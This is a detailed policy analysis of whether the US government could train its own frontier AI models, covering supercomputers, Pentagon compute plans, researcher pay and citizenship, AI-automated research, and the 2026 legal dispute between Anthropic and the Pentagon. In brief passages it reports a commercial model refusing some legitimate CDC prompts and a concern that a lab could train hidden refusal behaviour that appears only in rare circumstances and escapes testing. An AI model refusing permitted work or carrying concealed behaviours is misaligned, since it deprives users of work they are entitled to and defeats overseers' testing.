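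The Defense Department's High Performance Computing Modernization Program provides supercomputers to military scientists and engineers. If the program spent its entire $215 million request for 2027 on chips at $50,000 each, it could buy 4,300, about as many as Lux has. It would buy far fewer, because the budget also has to cover staff, software and networks.

### Why a top-ranked supercomputer can be modest at AI training

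The TOP500 ranks machines by how fast they solve an enormous set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. A 64-bit number holds about 16 significant digits and a 16-bit number about three. Physicists need the extra digits because a simulation of a warhead or a storm moves forward in many small steps, each starting from the result of the one before, so rounding errors can build up until the answer is useless. Training a neural network tolerates more rounding error because each adjustment to the parameters is already a rough estimate from a small sample of text, and a little rounding adds little to the noise.

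A circuit that multiplies 64-bit numbers takes up much more of a chip than one that multiplies 8-bit numbers, so chip designers must choose which to favor. Lux can do 0.317 exaflops in 64-bit arithmetic and 20 exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, about 63 times as much. Another computer with the same 64-bit speed might be much slower than Lux at AI work.

In June 2026, LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, took first place on the TOP500 list with 2.198 exaflops, ahead of El Capitan's 1.809, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). LineShine has no GPUs and runs entirely on CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in any computer, according to the Associated Press' *Chinese supercomputer displaces US machines as world's fastest for first time* (2026). Its rank is therefore a poor guide to how quickly it could train a language model. The list also omits many company machines, because submitting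 results is voluntary.

Comparisons of AI speed can mislead too. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Oak Ridge's director, Stephen Streiffer, told Reuters that Lux would have three times El Capitan's AI performance. But El Capitan's 16.7 exaflops was measured on an AI benchmark, while the speeds listed for Lux, 20 exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic and 40 in 4-bit, are theoretical maximums. On the 16-bit basis used in the table, El Capitan is about four times as fast as Lux, a smaller lead than its eightfold advantage on the TOP500's measure, which doesn't reflect AI work.

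HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* gives Solstice and Equinox a combined 2,200 exaflops of "AI performance". That is 20 petaflops per chip, nearly nine times what a B200 can do in 16-bit arithmetic. The figure presumably refers to 4-bit arithmetic, which is more useful for running a finished model than for training one.

Scheduling is another obstacle. National laboratories usually divide a machine's time among many research projects, while a large training run needs most of the machine for weeks without a break. Giving El Capitan to an AI project for two months would halt its main work for that time.

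### The Genesis Mission

The White House announced the Genesis Mission in November 2025. The Energy Department leads the effort, which aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Lux is the mission's first supercomputer (Amir, 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*). The mission produced 297 projects in its first year (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*).

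Much of the computing behind the Genesis Mission belongs to companies. In October 2026 the White House announced that 11 companies had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits, which are prepaid time on the companies' machines. According to Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and the other contributors included Anthropic and Google. The pledges are worth about eight times the $293 million that the Energy Department offered research teams in its main funding round.

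If all $2.4 billion were credits, it would be enough to rent about 137,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each. The real amount is smaller, because part of the pledge is software and the companies set the prices used to value their gifts. Credits also run out, and the companies keep the chips. That hardly matters to a chemist who needs a model for a few weeks, but donations are an unreliable source of computing power for an agency that wants to train frontier models year after year, particularly when some donors are frontier labs that need the same chips.

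Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who leads the mission, disputes reports that his office is taking money from other research to pay for it, according to Zhang.

### Who controls the chips

Government agencies get computing power under several arrangements, which give them very different degrees of control:

| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Who decides what runs on them | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
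| Government machine | The agency | The agency | El Capitan |
| Shared machine at a national laboratory | Depends on the agreement | The agency and its partners | Solstice |
| Classified cloud region | The cloud company | The agency, within the capacity it rents | Secret regions of commercial clouds |
| Private data center on military land | Normally the company | The company and its customers | Planned sites at Fort Bliss and Dugway |

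A classified cloud region is a group of data centers that a cloud company sets apart for secret government work. It has no connection to the public internet, and its staff hold security clearances. An agency that uses the region controls its own data and chooses which programs to run, but the company decides how many chips to install and when to replace them. An agency that suddenly wants 50,000 more chips has to persuade the company to add them. Cloud companies have so far had little reason to build a training cluster of that size in a classified region, because they could not rent it to anyone else after the government finished with it.

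The government does not necessarily control the computing power in data centers on military land. In February 2026 the Army offered land at four bases to developers of commercial data centers, and in March it picked companies for Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, DefenseScoop reported. It is using Enhanced Use Leases, under which a company rents military land that the service does not currently need and pays in cash or in kind. Unless a lease reserves some capacity for the military, the Army would be only the landlord, and the company would decide which customers use the chips.

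A military base does offer space and protection, which have become more valuable. In March 2026 DefenseScoop also reported drone strikes on three Amazon data centers, probably the first publicly confirmed combat damage to a large American company's data center. The strikes are a reason to put chips in hardened buildings, whoever owns them.

### What the AI Arsenal would buy

The AI Arsenal would give the Pentagon many more chips of its own. Besides the hardened data centers and their GPUs, the Department of War's request covers regional centers inside and outside the continental United States, which would support the "strategic training core" and day-to-day operations. Small units in containers would let a headquarters in the field keep running its models if it lost its link to a distant data center.

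The department has not published a number of chips or a power requirement, but the $33.7 billion for procurement allows a rough estimate:

1. If the Pentagon divided the money as Alphabet does, 65 percent of it, or $21.9 billion, would go to computing hardware and the rest to buildings.
2. At $50,000 per B200-class chip, related equipment included, that buys 438,000 chips.
3. A B200 draws about 1 kilowatt. A data center needs roughly twice the power of its chips, according to Epoch AI, so 438,000 chips need about 880 megawatts.

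The price is the weakest of these assumptions, because large buyers negotiate in private and newer chips cost more. The hardware for Colossus cost $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip, but those chips were less than half as fast as a B200. Hardened buildings that meet intelligence standards will also cost more than Alphabet's. The table varies both assumptions:

| | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
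| Share of money spent on computing hardware | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Cost per chip | $70,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Chips | 241,000 | 438,000 | 674,000 |
| Power | 480 megawatts | 880 megawatts | 1,350 megawatts |
| H100-equivalents | 550,000 | 1 million | 1.5 million |

In the middle case, the AI Arsenal would be five times as fast as Colossus was in March 2025 and about 18 times as fast as El Capitan and Lux combined. It would make the Pentagon by far the largest known government owner of AI chips in the country.

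Private sites have grown since March 2025. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold each year and their power demand doubled each year. If those trends have held, the largest private site now draws about 1,000 megawatts and has the speed of about a million H100s. The Pentagon's whole purchase, spread over all its sites, would then roughly equal that one private site. It would also roughly equal what Meta's frontier lab was using at the end of 2025.

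### Could the AI Arsenal train a frontier model?

It could, if the Pentagon kept enough of the chips together. If the training core got a quarter of them, about 110,000, and ran them at 40 percent of their maximum speed, it could do 10²⁶ operations in 12 days. If experiments and failed runs took ten times as much computing as the final run, as OpenAI's spending in 2024 suggests, the whole effort would take about four months. It would probably take longer, since research and reinforcement learning use chips less efficiently.

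Dividing the hardware among sites would make this harder. In ordinary training, the chips work on different pieces of text and then combine their adjustments before taking the next step, many thousands of times. Combining them takes a fraction of a second inside one building, but distant sites need expensive fiber-optic links, and chips sit idle during every delay. Pilz and colleagues still expect companies to spread training runs over several locations, because no single location can supply enough power, so money and engineering can reduce the problem of distance. The Pentagon would also have to encrypt the traffic between its sites. Containers in the field, with weak or broken connections, could not take part.

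The request is unclear about whether the training core would be one large site or a network of regional centers. A military has good reasons to prefer the network. Eight sites of 110 megawatts each are easier to connect to the grid than one of 880, and an enemy cannot destroy them all in a single attack. Commanders will also want chips nearby for operations. If the core and the operational centers share machines, demand for running models would peak during a war and take chips away from training.

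Construction would take years. The Energy Department's Lux system took about 13 months to go from announcement to ranking, even though it has less than 1 percent as many chips as the middle estimate and stands at a laboratory that already had buildings, power and experienced staff. The Pentagon would have to build and accredit secure facilities at several sites, and it cannot sign the contracts until Congress appropriates the money.

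Frontier labs will keep growing in the meantime. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If it only doubled each year after that, OpenAI would have the equivalent of about 14 million H100s at the end of 2028, 14 times as many as the AI Arsenal in the middle case. Pilz and colleagues project that by June 2030 the leading machine would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9,000 megawatts, though they doubt that any one site could get that much power. The AI Arsenal would have about 5 percent of that machine's speed.

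More efficient training methods would help the Pentagon too, if it could learn them. By the time the training core opened, a small part of its capacity would probably be enough to produce a model as capable as the best of 2026. To compete with the best models of 2029, the Pentagon would need more chips than the request would buy, unless its researchers found methods much more efficient than the labs'.

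## Where do the leading researchers work?

Nearly everyone who has led the training of a frontier model works at one of a few companies. In the United States, perhaps 60 to 150 people have directed a major part of a frontier training run, and a new program would need 12 to 30 such people. The Pentagon could afford to pay them, since Anthropic's payroll equals about half a percent of the department's 2027 budget request. But federal rules cap most civil service salaries at $197,200, while Anthropic's average employee costs the company about $1.3 million a year. Many leading researchers also grew up abroad, and only citizens can get a full security clearance.

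### How many people can lead a training run

Nobody publishes a count of leading researchers, but a company's total staff sets an upper limit on how many it employs. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). It was already training frontier models with the smaller staff, which included salespeople and lawyers, so training such models takes fewer than a thousand people.

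Author lists are a poor guide to how many people lead the work. OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, while Google's 2023 report on its first Gemini models had more than 900, many of whom made small contributions.

A training run has roughly six parts that need experienced leaders:

- choosing and cleaning the data
- using small experiments to decide the model's size and design
- writing the software that coordinates tens of thousands of chips
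- keeping the run going when hardware fails
- reinforcement learning
- testing the result

If each part of the work needs two to five such people, a lab has 12 to 30. Five American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) would then have 60 to 150 between them. This is a guess based on how the work divides, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. It leaves out people who have left the labs and deputies who could take on these roles.

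On these numbers, a government that wanted one experienced team would have to recruit about a fifth of the people in the country who have done this work. It could also train its own researchers. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, two of Anthropic's founders, were physicists before they worked on language models. A small group left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021, so a few people can take much of the necessary knowledge with them.

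### How companies gathered the researchers

The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who took jobs in industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to almost 70 percent in 2020, according to a 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. MIT IDE, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presents their work in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*. The yearly rate at which companies hired professors also rose eightfold after 2006. Stanford University's 2023 AI Index found that fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs took a government job in 2021.

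Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021, according to Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company author grew much less, from 22 percent in 2000 to 38 percent in 2020. Universities therefore still employed many researchers who could publish at those conferences, but few who had trained a very large model.

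The pattern continued in 2025, when companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models and universities produced one on their own, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Companies and universities jointly produced five more, which leaves at most two for governments and everyone else. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. Epoch AI selects the models by hand, so small changes in these counts mean little.

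Companies have tended to hire the researchers a government would also want. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, a study based on a large open catalog of research papers, found that young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move to industry. After the move, their papers tended to be less original and have less impact. Secrecy may explain part of that drop, because companies have good reason not to publish their best results.

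Leading researchers who change jobs usually move to another company. Noam Shazeer helped invent the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. In 2024 Google brought him back through a $2.7 billion deal to license his start-up's technology, and less than two years later he left for OpenAI, according to the Chinese commentary *全网吹爆Noam加盟，但OpenAI的亏损账单又厚了一页* (钛媒体, 2026).

### What the labs pay

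The $197,200 ceiling is the 2026 limit for the General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar federal staff. An agency can seek approval to pay as much as a cabinet secretary earns, about $253,000, for a post it considers critical, and only the president can approve more. The Pentagon has other special authorities for scientists and outside experts, but none allows pay close to $1 million.

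Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculated from the company's prospectus that Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its employees in the third quarter, or $106,920 per person per month. That is about $1.28 million a year, six and a half times the federal salary ceiling. The comparison slightly overstates the gap because Anthropic's figure includes shares and benefits, while the federal salary excludes a pension and health insurance. But Anthropic's figure is also an average that includes office staff, and the leading researchers probably get far more.

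OpenAI's British subsidiary employed an average of 110 people in 2025 at a cost of £258 million, mostly for salaries and share awards, according to *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026). *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that most of Amodei's pay was in stock.

The evidence for the most famous sums is weaker. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He was competing with Meta for these people and had reason to make its offers look extravagant. Kabir mentions a researcher who joined Meta for a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and left after a year. Such packages normally pay out in shares over several years, so the researcher probably received only a fraction of it.

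| Pay | Amount | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ceiling for most federal staff, 2026 | $197,200 | Documented in federal pay tables |
| Usual limit for critical federal posts | About $253,000 | Documented in federal pay tables |
| Average Anthropic employee, yearly rate | $1.28 million | Calculated from a company filing |
| Average employee of OpenAI's British arm, 2025 | £2.3 million (about $3.1 million) | Calculated from company accounts |
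| Anthropic's chief executive, 2025 | $18 million | Documented in a company filing |
| Meta's signing bonuses, 2025 | $100 million | Said by a competitor |
| Meta's largest package | Over $1 billion | Reported in the press |

Matching lab salaries would take only a small share of the defense budget. Hiring 30 leaders at $10 million a year and 300 engineers at Anthropic's average cost would require about $690 million, or 0.05 percent of the Pentagon's 2027 request. But Congress would have to let a civil servant earn about forty times as much as the defense secretary, which is hard to imagine outside an emergency.

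The federal pay scale doesn't apply to scientists at most national laboratories, including Lawrence Livermore, because they work for the contractors that run the sites. But the government limits the pay it will reimburse to well under $1 million per person.

Shares may do more than salaries to keep people at a company. Anthropic's employees own stock worth an estimated $232 billion at the price the company set for its stock market listing in November, or about $44 million each, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026). If that estimate includes the seven founders, who hold about $19.9 billion each, the average for everyone else is closer to $18 million. At least 400 early hires have $100 million or more. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35 percent after the company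 reports its 2026 results.

As those limits expire, more researchers will be able to afford to work for a government salary. They would first have to give up some of their company stock or get a waiver, because federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect companies whose shares they own. This restriction would cover most of the work of someone hired to train AI models.

### Citizenship, secrecy and tools

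The US government grants full security clearances only to US citizens and restricts most civil service jobs to them. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of the leading AI researchers working in the United States in 2022 had taken their first degrees in China, and 37 percent in the United States. A first degree is only a rough guide to nationality, and some of those who studied abroad have since become US citizens.

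If the same proportions hold among the people who direct frontier training runs, only about 20 to 55 of them earned their first degree in the United States. A government program that needed 12 to 30 of these people would have to recruit a large part of that group, plus any naturalized citizens who could pass the background checks. Having close family in China can delay or prevent a security clearance.

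The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017, and 80 percent in the last year alone, according to Stanford HAI. This hurts companies first, since they can hire immigrants on arrival. The effect on a government that hires only citizens would come years later.

Much of the work need not be secret, however. Developers can train a model on public text using unclassified computers, and national laboratories already employ foreign scientists on unclassified research. Citizenship becomes a firm barrier once a program uses secret data or classifies its methods. A government that feared the theft of its model would probably want to classify the methods from the start.

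Even for citizens, the background investigation for a top secret clearance commonly takes months, while a company can have the same researcher at work within weeks. Once cleared, the researcher may work on a network with no outside connection, using only software and AI models that security officials have approved.

Researchers with restricted access to AI tools are now at a serious disadvantage. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's typical researcher uses AI agents worth more than $600 a day at public prices, and that the top tenth use more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 for the typical researcher and more than $1.75 million for one in the top tenth. To match typical use, an agency would have to provide each researcher with agents worth about three-quarters of the top ordinary salary, in addition to the chips for experiments.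 Leading researchers have little reason to join a program that offers neither the agents nor the chips.

Defense agencies' limits on publishing matter less than they once did, because frontier labs have become secretive too. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. A researcher who wants to publish freely will be happier at a university than at a frontier lab or a defense agency.

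### The Pentagon's AI workforce

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts required AI skills, so it did not know how many AI specialists it had. The department had described the types of AI work and listed some occupations that do it, such as computer scientists. But it had not made anyone responsible for marking those jobs in its personnel databases or set a schedule for doing so. Without those records, the department cannot forecast how many people it will need.

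GAO recommended that the department assign responsibility, set a timeline and make its staffing plans consistent. In August 2024 the department promised to code the jobs by September 2026 and finish identifying the workforce by March 2027, and said it needed more money to do this. By September 2025 it had sent GAO no further information. GAO considered the recommendation on consistent plans partly followed and the rest still open.

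Meanwhile the department was losing staff. In April 2025 Politico reported that nearly everyone at CDAO's Defense Digital Service was resigning. *GAO Says DOD Hasn't Analyzed Impact Of Workforce Cuts* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that about 10 percent of the department's civilian employees left during 2025, and that officials did not consistently analyze the effect on military readiness. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, adds that officials saw some benefits from reorganization but also strained capacity, and that the 2026 budget request included further cuts. Because the department had not identified its AI specialists, it could not have known how many of them were leaving.

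The government has tried several ways to bring in technologists. In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in a reserve unit called Detachment 201. One of them, Bob McGrew, had overseen the training of frontier models as OpenAI's chief research officer. The four advise the Army for a few weeks a year, so they can help it make better decisions about what to buy, but they cannot run a research program in that time.

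The US Tech Force, which the Trump administration announced in December 2025, is larger. The administration planned to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms across the government. They could help agencies adopt and test commercial models. But two years is a short time to learn to train frontier models, and many would be ready to lead just as their terms ended.

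### What the government already has

The main reason to think the government may have the necessary talent is the staff of the national laboratories and the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA has long been one of the country's largest employers of mathematicians. Livermore's staff keep a single program running across El Capitan's 44,000 chips, which is close to what engineers at an AI lab do during a training run. The government may therefore already have people for two of the six parts, the response to hardware failures and the software that coordinates the chips.

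It is weaker in the parts that depend on trial and error with language models, such as choosing data and designing reinforcement learning tasks. Frontier labs keep their experimental results in these areas private. Good physicists and mathematicians can learn the work, as Anthropic's founders did, but they would need the chips and time to repeat many of those experiments.

Some specialists will accept lower pay for work they believe in. Bertrand Rondepierre left Google DeepMind and now runs France's military AI agency. Fore reports that Anthropic has increasingly tried to hire people who care more about the work than the money. Such people might consider a public program if they thought it safer or more important than a private one. Others would refuse to build AI for a military at any salary. Appeals to public service could plausibly fill a testing office with capable people. A full training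 team would be harder to recruit, because several dozen specialists would have to make the same choice at about the same time.

### Will AI replace the researchers?

The shortage of people would matter less if AI could do the research. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

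A simple formula shows how much this could speed up research. If AI takes over a share p of the work and does it instantly, while people do the rest at their old pace, then:

Speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p)

A share of 26 percent gives a speed-up of 1.35. Doubling the pace requires a share of 50 percent, and a tenfold gain requires 90 percent, because the tasks that people still do limit the overall speed. The formula leaves out AI's help with work that people still lead, so the real gain could be larger. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is consistent with this calculation. The company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

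By OpenAI's count, its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor in its research organization by mid-August, whereas before June they had worked less than the people did. OpenAI also announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

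People still make most of the important choices. They set OpenAI's research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning accounts for a tiny part of what the agents write. Agents also need help with longer tasks. More than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks they completed successfully required at least one human intervention.

The role of human judgment in research may change next. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Choosing the next step is a narrower skill than choosing the project, but researchers spend much of their day making such choices.

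For now, AI agents probably make the few people who direct research more valuable and ordinary research engineers easier to replace. Someone with good judgment can now test several ideas at once, and a poor idea wastes more computing power than before. A government team could manage with fewer engineers, but it would still need the dozen or more leaders who are hardest to recruit.

The labs also have the best research systems first, because they can use a new model internally before anyone outside can, and they may keep some of that ability to themselves. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's listing documents, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A lab with that plan has little reason to sell its best research system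 to a competing program, even a public one.

Full automation would change the government's position more. The Decoder reported that Anthropic has described a scenario in which AI systems improve themselves and only computing power limits the pace. A government would then need a copy of a system that can do the research and enough chips to run it, but it would no longer need to outbid Meta for researchers. At first, only a frontier lab could supply such a system.

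## What does the Pentagon get by buying from frontier labs?

Buying access gets the Pentagon custom versions of models it could not train today, mostly on its own terms and for very little money. Its mid-2025 agreements with four frontier labs allow up to $800 million in total, about what Anthropic alone now spends on computing in a week. The Pentagon has much less influence over how the labs build their models, because its contracts are a tiny part of their revenue. When Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use in 2026, the department went far beyond canceling its contracts, and the courts are still deciding how much of its response was legal.

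### What the department has bought

In July 2025 CDAO announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, "each with a $200M ceiling", according to Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*. The awards were for AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks. A ceiling is the most the department may spend under an agreement, and Breaking Defense (2025) noted that the department would spend the full $800 million only if it exercised all its options. When the Pentagon signed the OpenAI agreement, it committed only about $2 million of the $200 million.

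The Army's agreement with Palantir, signed in August 2025, has a much higher ceiling of $10 billion over ten years. Palantir is not a frontier lab, but its software runs the labs' models, so some of the Pentagon's spending on frontier models reaches the labs through other companies. The $800 million does not include that spending.

Most defense staff use these models through GenAI.mil, a service for office work and other routine tasks. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the department announced the addition of ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the service, about 500,000 of them nearly every day. At the start of the second Trump administration,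 roughly 80,000 had used generative AI, some of it "homebrew" models from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a higher count from the Pentagon's top AI officer. The two officials may have counted different things, but by either figure the number of users has grown at least twentyfold.

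Buying access does not remove the need for chips. Cameron Stanley, who heads CDAO, said at the same conference as Mazol that the department lacked the computing capacity to use AI in everything. He wants to match the size of the model to the task, which would make each answer cheaper.

### How much the Pentagon's business matters to a lab

Anthropic's agreement was for two years, so its $200 million ceiling averages $25 million a quarter. The table compares both sums with the company's revenue:

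| | Share of third-quarter 2025 revenue ($1.4 billion) | Share of third-quarter 2026 revenue ($17 billion) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole ceiling, $200 million | 14% | 1.2% |
| Quarterly average, $25 million | 1.8% | 0.15% |

Anthropic now earns as much as the contract ceiling in about 26 hours. The sum was always trivial for Google, at less than 0.2 percent of Alphabet's quarterly revenue.

Defense matters more to Anthropic than the size of its Pentagon contract suggests, because many of its other customers also work for the government. The company told a court that losing all business with federal agencies and defense contractors could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the contract's ceiling. The Pentagon's influence over Anthropic therefore comes more from its sway over these other customers than from its own purchases.

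In the early 1960s it had far more weight with the makers of integrated circuits, the chips that put many transistors on one piece of silicon. The economist John Tilton gave these figures in his 1971 study of the semiconductor industry, except for the last column, which is the product of production and share:

| Year | US production | Average price | Share bought for defense and space | Value of that share |
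| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1962 | $4 million | $50.00 | 100% | $4 million |
| 1964 | $41 million | $18.50 | 85% | $35 million |
| 1966 | $148 million | $5.05 | 53% | $78 million |
| 1968 | $312 million | $2.33 | 37% | $115 million |

Texas Instruments and Fairchild had invented the integrated circuit largely with their own money, so the government shaped the industry without designing the product. Few other buyers would pay $50 for a chip, and government orders for the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo guidance computer gave manufacturers the experience that brought the price down. The military could insist on strict reliability tests, and it often required that a second company be able to make the same part so that no single supplier could hold up a program. A frontier lab would be very unlikely to give a competitor its model so that the competitor could serve as a second supplier.

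Government purchases grew almost thirtyfold in six years, but the government's share fell by nearly two-thirds because commercial demand grew faster. With frontier models, commercial demand came first, and the Pentagon was never the main customer.

### What a small customer can still demand

The department has nevertheless gotten a lot from the labs, including versions of their models made for government use. Anthropic has offered Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, since March 2025. OpenAI and xAI supply ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon rolls out ChatGPT and Grok built for 'warfighter needs'*. Adapting a model is cheap enough for a lab to do even for a modest contract.

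*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, contains the most detailed public account of such an arrangement. Software around the commercial version of Claude can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's version can only record risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Claude Gov's usage rules were also looser, and by January 2026 they allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

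A custom version matters because a commercial model can refuse an agency's prompts. In 2025, the commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

Classified work takes longer to arrange. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top secret facility clearance. Mazol said the department will put frontier models on its secret and top secret networks and in its most restricted programs.

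### The dispute over usage limits

In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that similar wording be added to every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

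Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. The company also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei offered to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted one.

The department held that the law and the military chain of command, not a vendor, should set the limits. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later said that Anthropic had wanted the department to call it in real time for an exception to either limit. Having to make that call in the middle of an operation would be a serious problem. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the district court's order, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

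On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The department then canceled its Anthropic contracts and began removing Claude from its systems, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Around the same time, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon, which included a "safety layer" that Amodei, a competitor, called "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

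Hegseth used two laws to label Anthropic a risk, so the company had to bring two cases:

| | Defense procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Court | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
| First ruling | Suspended the label, March 26 | Refused to suspend the label, April 8 |
| Main ruling | Struck down the label, August 27 | Upheld the label 2–1, September 25 |

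Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She pointed out that, one day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. She blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but left the department free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court's majority found it reasonable to treat Anthropic as a risk after its refusal and rejected the retaliation claim, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down during important operations.

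Much of the disagreement is about whether Anthropic could cause such a failure. In Lin's court, the company presented evidence that it cannot see, change or switch off a model once the department has it, and the government did not rebut this. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing the two usage limits, which were purely contractual. The government instead raised the concern that Anthropic might secretly train its own judgments into a model before delivering it. This is technically possible, since training determines what a model refuses to do. The department and its cloud providers test each new model before using it and would probably notice frequent refusals, but they might miss a behavior that appears only in rare circumstances.

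The appeals court's ruling stands for now, so the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of the purchases that the second law covers. Lin's ruling removed the wider bans. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for using a dictionary to define key terms when Congress had indicated which threats it meant. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, says the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

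### Powers that do not depend on the size of a contract

The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Congress must renew periodically, lets the president require companies to accept national defense orders and fill them before others. The government still pays, but the company's duty to deliver does not depend on how much the government buys. The act also lets the government demand information from companies that sell it nothing. The Biden administration used that power in a 2023 executive order that required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

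It is less clear that the act could have given Hegseth what he wanted. Under the regulations for priority orders, a company can normally reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its usual terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold Claude without the two limits. The government could have replied that the limits were a policy about use and that the product was the same with or without them. A successful order could have compelled Anthropic to deliver an existing model, but it could not have made researchers stay and build a better one.

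Exclusion is a blunter power, and the dispute showed that it can also affect a lab's business outside the Pentagon. Before the March injunction, defense contractors had begun looking for ways to stop using Claude, and more than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about working with it. In court, the Justice Department described the label much more narrowly than Hegseth had in his post. It said that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and even to write some Pentagon software, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

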